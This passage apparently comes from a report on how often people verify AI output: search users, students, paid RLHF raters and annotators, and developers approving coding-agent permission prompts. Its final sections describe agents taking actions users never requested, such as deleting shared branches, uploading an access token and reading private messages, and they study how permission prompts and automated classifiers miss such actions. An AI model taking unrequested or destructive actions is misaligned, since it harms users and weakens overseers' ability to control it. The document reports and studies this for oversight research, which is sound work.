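People report far more checking than the logs show. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% said they always or often click on the links in AI search answers, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) describes a King's College London survey of 1,000 university students, in which 15% said they always verify AI output and 28% said they usually do. Another 19% said they rarely or never do, although 85% of the students who use AI had found problems in its work.

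Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*. They surveyed 211 computing students after each of seven assignments. Depending on the assignment, 93% to 100% of those who had used AI said they had verified its output in some way.

These results are hard to compare because they are shares of different things:

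| Who | Share of what | What counted as checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Google users | Visits to pages with a summary | Clicking on a link in the summary | 1% |
| Online participants | Answers with citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% |
| The same participants | People | Doing so at least once in ten answers | 42.1% |
| People who had seen AI search answers | People | Saying they always or often click | 33% |
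| UK students | People | Saying they always or usually verify | 43% |
| Computing students who used AI | Students, per assignment | Reporting any method of verification | 93–100% |

The second and third rows describe the same mouse movements in different units, and one figure is more than four times the other. In surveys, changing which people are counted can have an even larger effect. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder gives 4% from the same research because it counts all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* wrongly describes the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which understates the rate they reported by a factor of about ten.

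Much of the computing students' high rate comes from counting students rather than answers. A student who received ten answers during an assignment and verified one would count as having verified, despite checking only 10% of the answers. The definition of checking was also very broad. The most popular method overall, chosen by 71% to 82% of students, was "manual reasoning", which may involve no more than reading the answer and thinking about it. About 19% used only this method and 3% used no method at all, so roughly 78% tested the output or searched the web.

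Even that 78% includes checks that were part of the homework. In the algorithms assignment, which required students to write tests, 88% of AI users reported testing, compared with 27.5% in the design assignment. Rates of web searching, the check closest to opening a source, ranged from 32.5% to 56%. The course also taught students to assess AI output and asked them after each assignment how they had done it, which would encourage them both to check and to say they had. The researchers included only students who had completed all seven assignments and surveys, who may be more conscientious than the rest.

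Differences in units probably don't explain the whole gap between the Reuters Institute's 33% and Pew's 1%. They could if the people who click saw very few summaries. Suppose three people in ten each see 10 summaries a month and click on half of them, while the other seven each see 200 and never click. Three in ten people then click often, yet they click on only 15 of the 1,430 summaries, or about 1%. But this requires the people who never click to see 20 times as many summaries as the others, which seems unlikely.

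Other differences narrow the gap between the survey and the logs a little. Survey respondents may be thinking only of summaries they noticed, or may include clicks on ordinary results, which would raise the comparable figure from the logs to about 9% of visits. People probably also remember the times they opened a source better than the many times they didn't, and some will want to appear careful. The Reuters Institute considers its results broadly in line with web-tracking data. Both indicate that most people don't click regularly, but the survey still suggests a much higher rate than the logs.

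### What a real check involves

Opening a source is only the first step in checking an AI answer properly, as Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) show in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*. They watched 16 academic researchers each spend 30 minutes using AI tools for work they had already planned. Participants thought aloud and didn't know until afterwards that the study was about verification.

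To check a claim thoroughly, a participant had to find a source, confirm that it existed, decide whether it was reliable, find the relevant passage and compare it with the AI's wording. One participant wanted to confirm that a paper discussed "mind perception theory". They copied the phrase from ChatGPT and searched the paper for it, but got no results until they removed the word "theory". Others who searched the same way failed because the AI had rephrased the source or because they couldn't remember its exact wording.

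Checks failed at other steps too. Some links led to missing pages or the wrong paper. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Such references have also appeared in court filings. Some papers had promising titles but didn't support the point the AI cited them for, and participants discovered this only by opening them. To judge whether a source was reliable, one person looked up the author's publications and affiliations in a research directory. Another opened a paper but still rejected it because an AI search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

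Six participants put off checking, saying they would verify information when they used it in their research, for example when writing a paper. This saves effort on material they never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Six participants also noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One saw that the AI had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4V, a different version of the model, and said it "kind of doesn't matter" for their purposes. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because that was central to their work.

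Participants who knew the subject often checked an answer because they noticed that it clashed with what they knew. Those who were new to a topic sometimes accepted an answer because it sounded plausible, although others were more careful because the topic was unfamiliar. People often ask AI about subjects they don't know well, where they are least likely to notice an error.

The study can't provide a checking rate. Someone was watching the participants, which may have made them more careful. Thinking aloud also mostly captures deliberate choices, so the researchers usually had nothing to record when people accepted an answer without thinking about it.

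### Questions too trivial to check

A reasonable defence of the low rates in the logs is that many questions aren't worth checking. Someone who wants to know which year a film came out loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong. The typical AI summary in Pew Research Center's data was only 67 words long, and opening a source could easily take longer than reading the summary. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they trust AI answers, one said the answers save time and are "usually close to what I'm looking for". Ding and colleagues' participants could ask about anything and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. Under the decision rule, skipping most of these checks would be sensible.

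This defence also requires people to check more when the stakes are higher. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents say they do this for health and politics, and the academics checked claims central to their research more carefully than minor ones. But this evidence comes from small observations and self-reports, and the click rates above combine questions about film dates with medical questions. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study rarely opened references even though their task was to judge accuracy, so we can't safely assume that people check when accuracy matters.

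People also have to recognise which answers need a check. If 5% of AI summaries were wrong, and every click on a cited link came from a wrong summary, people would still open a cited source for only a fifth of the errors. Clicks on ordinary results would raise the total enough to cover all the errors in principle, but many of those clicks are probably normal browsing, since people click on results even more often when there is no summary to check.

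## How much checking paid raters and annotators do

Many paid raters work to a timer, so extra checking can reduce their pay or their chances of future work, while the harm from a missed error falls on someone else. As a result, they may not check more than people searching the web do, even though judging AI outputs is their job.

In a typical RLHF task, a rater reads a user's prompt and two answers, checks any facts that seem to matter, and records which answer is better. Some tasks ask for a score for a single answer or a written reason. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In labelling work, the rater assigns categories to an item or confirms that an existing label is correct. Developers use the labels to train models or as the correct answers when testing them.

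Fact-checking is the easiest of these steps to skip, because raters must enter a score to submit a task, but the score doesn't show whether they verified anything. There seems to be no published log of how often commercial raters open a source, so the best evidence about their checking comes from their instructions and time limits.

### What fits into the time limit

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes the instructions for people who rated answers from Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They had to judge whether it was specific, up to date and coherent, and whether it contained misleading information. To check for misleading information, they were supposed to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search. The guidelines included the words "You do not need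 to perform a rigorous fact check".

In one example from the guidelines, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called this error minor, which is reasonable if the question is only who Michael Jackson is. But another example was about the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a wrong number could hurt someone.

Google told Alba that workers who were worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone or presentation. It said that ratings don't directly affect the model's output and that it has other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed workers' claims that an automated system flagged them for exceeding time targets. One of those workers, Ed Stackhouse, rated Bard's answers for the contractor Appen. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) quotes him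 as saying raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15 to verify.

In September 2025, people rating Gemini's answers through the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that they had 15 minutes, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays one rater's account of feeling pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but doesn't directly affect its models. Even if that is true, hurried ratings would give Google a misleading measurement.

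Suppose a 500-word answer makes 20 checkable claims. Reading it once at 240 words a minute takes just over two minutes.

| Time limit | Time left after reading | Time per claim | Claims that could get a two-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27 min 55 s | 84 seconds | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 12 min 55 s | 39 seconds | 6 |
| 3 minutes | 55 s | 3 seconds | 0 |

Two minutes is not long for a thorough check. If one of the 20 claims is false and the rater picks claims to check at random, the chance of reaching the false one falls from 65% to 30% when the limit drops from 30 minutes to 15. A rater who knows the subject can do better by starting with the claims that look doubtful. A rater comparing two answers of this length in 15 minutes has 16 seconds per claim. The table's figures also leave no time for scoring or writing a reason. The three-minute row may understate how much checking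 Google's raters could do, because the answers with that deadline may have been shorter.

More recent accounts suggest that conditions vary widely between projects. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes working for an unnamed AI-training platform whose software treated mouse movement as a sign of work. Workers whose productivity score fell below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. Salomons began moving the mouse while reading, and then stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching video. If others did the same, the platform was driving its more careful readers away from the tasks that needed them. Some tasks also had timers, and Salomons writes that the software could reassign the work when time ran out. This is one worker's experience, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, also lists time pressure and unclear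 evaluation metrics among their working conditions.

By contrast, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) describes a project at the data company Mercor in which each task took several hours. Workers wrote a question, an ideal answer and detailed criteria for judging answers, and other workers reviewed the result. But one worker's next project was more hurried. On a Sunday evening she was offered work rating chatbot conversations, with training 45 minutes later, and she worked until she had to sleep.

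### When a model suggests the label

Some developers try to save time by having a model propose each label, so annotators only have to review it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, such as distrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

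Some annotators had no help. Some saw a list of themes picked by GPT-4, with or without a note that the suggestions came from AI. Others saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |

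The suggestions didn't save any time. Reviewers probably spent some of the extra seconds on an added question about how good the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewing is slower than labelling. People who saw the suggestions ended up much closer to the model, even though they spent at least as long on the task. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

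Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to compute GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had no help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list, although its answers were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when graded against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

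The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers. Annotators without help found 4 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while those shown GPT-4's list found 19.

Some of the extra labels may have been correct. Someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may draw attention to it. The experiment had no expert answer key, so its results can't distinguish useful reminders from overreliance. The annotators felt more confident with suggestions, and they did no worse on questions that tested basic understanding. But grading a model against labels it helped to produce is a problem even if the extra labels were correct, because the grade partly measures how persuasive its suggestions were.

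Quality control could easily miss this because companies often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, and the suggestions made all five people far more likely to agree with GPT-4 and so with one another. Schroeder and colleagues used online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might resist the suggestions more. But Shi and colleagues' raters, whose questions had right answers, also did worse with AI help when the model was wrong.

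### Auditing people's preferences

It is harder to tell whether raters have judged carefully when they are asked which answer is better, since there may be no correct choice. One approach is to test whether they recognise their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to read pairs of AI answers, pick the better one and explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, with a heading that said they had chosen it.

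Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. Justifications for swapped answers were about as long as those for answers participants had actually chosen, and took about as much time to write. So a company that asks raters to justify their choices can't assume that a fluent justification reflects a careful comparison.

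The 91% doesn't measure how many labels are bad, because in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers and the software records the original choice. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, perhaps because they took it for a glitch. In a questionnaire afterwards, some who had never reported a swap described it. Participants had to rely on memory because the page showed only one answer. If they had found the two answers about equally good, they had little reason to remember which one they picked. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the pairs may have been close in quality.

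Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model by randomly reversing some before training. With 10% reversed, the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank more quickly. For a small model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and for a larger one, when about 33% were.

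The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. A rater in a hurry is also most likely to guess on close pairs.

Another way to audit preferences is to compare the scores that one person gave to very similar items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which happened in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

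The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because it includes prompts that were similar but not equally harmful, which a careful rater should score differently. But even on the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to mean the same thing, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

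When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, so their ratings didn't cancel out. However, consistent annotators aren't necessarily paying attention. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and rates everything as very harmful, which could account for some of the gap. The team also leaves open whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

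Fatigue could make people inconsistent too, and it may push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this but have no results yet. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If p₀ is the share of raters who would normally prefer such an answer, f is the fraction of ratings that people make under strain, and δ is the change that strain causes, the share in the data becomes

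p = p₀ + f × δ

If strain affects 20% of ratings and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would average out random mistakes but not this shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for fatigue by checking whether a rater's choices drift over a session, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Public datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task, so researchers outside the companies can't tell from most existing data how much fatigue matters.

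### Two datasets that people had already checked

Translating sentences into formal logic has more definite answers. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) re-checked parts of two datasets used to test this skill in AI models. Each item pairs English text with a logical formula that should mean the same thing. The researchers found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items.

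People had already reviewed both datasets. Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *FOLIO* that students and researchers with training in logic spent 980 hours building the dataset. That is about two hours for each of its 487 stories, including the writing. They reviewed the sentences, the formulas and the match between the two, then ran a program that tested whether the formulas were valid and led to the stated conclusions. But a program like this can't check whether a formula means the same as the English sentence. Most of the errors that Brunello and colleagues found in FOLIO were mismatches of this kind, although 29 items also had faulty syntax, which the program should have caught.

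Reviewers checked MALLS much more quickly. GPT-4 wrote both its sentences and its formulas. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used simple automatic filters on the first version and acknowledged in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* that they had not rigorously checked whether the formulas matched the sentences. For the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues recruited six graduate students with a background in logic to rate 1,000 items, with three students rating each item. The students had three hours for 500 items, or about 22 seconds per item. They rated 84.5% of the items as correct, and the share rose to 92.8% after the team filtered out common errors.

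One formula that Yang and colleagues present as free of errors shows how easy these mistakes are to miss. It is meant to represent the sentence "A grocery store sells food and household items." The formula has all the right parts but joins them with "and" where it needs "if … then", so it literally means that everything is a grocery store.

The 42% figures have limitations. About a quarter of the FOLIO items are whole stories of around six sentences, and Brunello and colleagues counted a story as wrong if any of its sentences was wrong. If errors were spread evenly, an error rate of about 27% per sentence would produce the 42.5%. The MALLS items were the first 100 in the test set, not a random sample. The two re-checkers, a PhD student and a research fellow, initially disagreed about whether the formula was correct on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, so other experts might get somewhat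 different totals. But the re-checkers found no errors in 213 items from a third dataset that instructors had validated with an automatic tool, which suggests that they weren't just unusually strict.

Flawed labels made models look better in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but the errors in FOLIO made them look worse, because a model that gave the right formula lost marks when the answer key was wrong. With the corrected labels, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2% instead of 50.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 61.5% instead of 48.4%. The errors had hidden most of the difference between the two models, which grew from 2.5 points to 12.7.

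Brunello and colleagues also looked for a way to correct such datasets without reviewing every item. A model labels each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and suggests replacements for those it labels wrong or uncertain. People review the uncertain formulas first, then those labeled wrong, and finally those labeled right.

With 42.5% of items wrong, a person reviewing them in random order must review about 76% of the dataset to make 90% of it correct, because 42.5% × (1 − 0.76) is about 10%. With Gemma's verdicts and replacements, the person would need to review only about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Part of this reduction comes from pointing reviewers to suspect items, and part comes from the model's replacements, which corrected many errors before anyone looked. If a model rewrote every formula and people reviewed the results in random order, they would reach 90% correct after reviewing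 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS.

These savings come from a simulation in which the reviewer corrects every wrong item they see. Real reviewers would miss some, and they would be looking at formulas a model had suggested. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators moved towards the model's suggestions in that situation. The method also relies on reviewers being able to leave until last the items that Gemma judged correct. In these tests, more than 97% of those items were correct. Brunello and colleagues advise checking a small sample before using the method on a new dataset or with a new model.

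### No effort, no expertise or real disagreement

A wrong or inconsistent label can come from a rater who didn't try, a rater who tried but didn't know enough, or a question with more than one defensible answer. Companies need to know which it is, because the remedies differ.

Some raters appear to skip the judging. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, attributes the report to 404 Media. The firings show that a "human" label may involve no human judgement, but not how common the practice is or whether the resulting labels were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues found a milder case in PRISM. An AI reply merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored it 1 on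 one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests that they hadn't read it properly the second time.

Companies can look for low effort by planting known errors or giving a rater the same item twice. Having several people rate each item also reduces errors if their mistakes are independent. If each of three raters is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³).

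Extra raters help much less when all of them lack the same knowledge. Bard's raters told Alba that they had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. If none of three raters knows the correct dose, they may all accept the same plausible number, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. Raters with expertise also need enough time. The students who rated MALLS knew some logic and voted in threes, but 22 seconds is very little time to work out what a formula literally means.

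Real disagreement can look like error in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and both may be rating carefully. Sentences in the logic datasets were often ambiguous too. Brunello and colleagues found more than one defensible reading for 51 of the 100 MALLS sentences, and in 32 of those cases the existing formula was acceptable. They could have reported an error rate of up to 74% instead of 42% if they had counted every formula that differed from their preferred reading as an error. Taking a majority vote on such items produces a single label but hides the disagreement. Clearer instructions, or an answer key that accepts several answers, would work better.

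Asking people to rate an item again helps separate these causes. If their answers change at random, they probably weren't trying or had no settled view. If they repeat an answer that experts agree is wrong, they probably lack knowledge. If the experts are also split, the question may be ambiguous. The test can miss low effort, because someone who always picks the first answer without reading will give the same answer both times if the order stays the same.

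## How closely people review what coding agents ask to do

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task in many steps with little help. A developer describes a change, and the agent reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests until the task looks finished. Some of these steps can do damage, so most agents can pause for the user's approval first. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code shows a permission prompt before it modifies a file or runs a command. The user can allow the action once, allow it and stop further prompts of that kind, or refuse.

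Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative of the common formats. A short command can reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script and read it to know what they are approving.

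The user also has to work out whether the command fits what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server, but the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine.

Reviewing finished code is different from approving an agent's commands. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed, and can reread it, run tests and ask for changes before anyone uses the code. An approved command runs immediately, and its effects may never appear in the diff. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, a kind of password, to a company computing cluster. A colleague could have read every line of code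 from that session without learning about the upload.

### Approvals, and prompts that never appear

Anthropic reported in March that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have started making fewer bad requests, and the approval rate alone can't show which. Users reject far more of the plans Claude presents before starting a task (39%).

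The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have ever switched off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). One click is enough to be counted, so the 62% doesn't measure how much work goes unwatched. A better guide is the share of interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off entirely, which is 25%.

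Users can also write standing rules that let certain shell commands run without approval each time, and 49.5% of those who use Claude Code from the command line have done so. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear. These cases show that bad approvals cause damage, but they don't measure how risky it is to switch prompts off, because people write incident reports only when something goes wrong.

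### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

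Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, a setting in which an AI classifier decides whether to block an action. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. As Anthropic described it in March, it doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The published totals are enough to fill in a table:

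| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, human reviewers added almost nothing to the classifier. The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and also counting those the testers refused raises the total to 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

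### How far to trust the tester study

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so someone who read a command to wipe the disk and remembered that it was in a test environment had little reason to refuse. The study's results don't distinguish that person from someone who clicked without reading. A developer at work would lose their own files, and might recognise the name of a real database in a command that would mean nothing to a tester.

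Suppose, generously, that half of the 910 testers who approved the command had noticed the danger and let it go because the environment wasn't real. Then 598 of the 1,053 testers, or 57%, would have noticed it, and the other 43% would still have missed a clearly dangerous command. The real catch rate could therefore be several times 13.6% and still be too low for a safeguard that works alone.

Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could other things. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest, and they might have missed it at the start too. Testers may also have come to expect only harmless prompts in this study after seeing 50 of them. Rest would help tired reviewers, but not those who had concluded that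 the agent was safe.

Developers face long runs of prompts in practice. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool and that manual review can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Gomes and McPeak, who make a rival tool, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of coding agents stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Like Anthropic, they were introducing an automated alternative to manual review.

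Anthropic published its study to justify making auto mode the default on several of its plans a week later. A month before publication, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team had told an audience that upcoming tests would show much lower risks than with "the average human reviewer", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The counts may still be right, but the company chose the test and used commands that were clearly dangerous. It also didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's own staff, so blocking too much probably doesn't explain the result.

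The classifier did worse on less obvious cases. The March version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic says the classifier usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the classifier didn't check some file edits.

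Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have followed Anthropic's advice to keep manual approval for riskier work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

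The comparison with the classifier is therefore valid for obviously dangerous commands, because people and the classifier judged the same commands and the gap was very large. It's also safe to conclude that showing people a command doesn't ensure that they read it, even when they are paid. Fatigue is likely but unproven. The 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate for other people or prompts.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each action individually. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the requested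 ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

Yan's participants had nothing at risk either, so the fake environment can't be the whole reason Anthropic's testers did so badly. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them were for something the user hadn't requested. Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command among many ordinary prompts, and people tend to miss problems more often when they are rare. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would allow, which probably made them more alert.

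Even so, they let through about 40% of the unrequested actions. Only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling, but 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many may have approved the call simply because they thought it was a good idea. Another group saw only the 10 actions that an AI reviewer had referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. They let through 46.1% of those, so fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions in a session this short.

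### What developers say they do

In a survey by Wu and colleagues from August and September 2026, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully developers review code seems to be a poor guide to how carefully they review actions.

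The 61% includes developers who still review some types of request closely. Only 21% of all respondents often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or other outside tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be sensible. It's harder to defend in safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, yet the 65 developers who worked on them reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of request. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom examined requests more closely to compensate.

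For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

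In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read these prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Sixteen people are too few to establish a rate, but the gap between 3 in 16 and the 48% reported by Salerno and colleagues is a reason not to rely on either figure.

Many developers try to focus on the prompts that look risky. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable use of limited time, and it would catch a command that openly deletes a folder, but not "python3 setup.py" if the script did the deleting. The tester study also suggests that people can overlook an openly dangerous command when they have stopped expecting one.

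### Where reviewers look

An eye-tracking experiment on code review suggests that self-reports can be wrong even when people try to be accurate. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. Labels marked some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the original code. Each passage had a label for some reviewers but not others, so any difference in how they looked at it came from the label rather than the code.

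The eye tracker recorded how long the reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long jumps suggest scanning. Reviewers spent longer on code with the AI label, including about 15 extra seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped just as far as they did on code without the AI label, although many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

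Twenty of the 32 reviewers said the label hadn't changed their approach, yet even they tended to pay some extra attention to the labelled passages or to the instruction printed with them. Fourteen reviewers said they used the instruction, which was supposedly what the developer had typed to get the code, so some of the extra time may have gone on comparing the two. Eye-movement length is also an imperfect measure of thoroughness, because someone can think harder without moving their eyes differently. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score how many the reviewers found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time improved their reviews.

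### Why an agent's work is hard to review

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some developers reviewed the agents' work very carefully. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. But the interviewees gave several reasons why such careful review is hard to keep up.

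People who review agents' work have to read a lot of code they didn't write. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out where to change a font size. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

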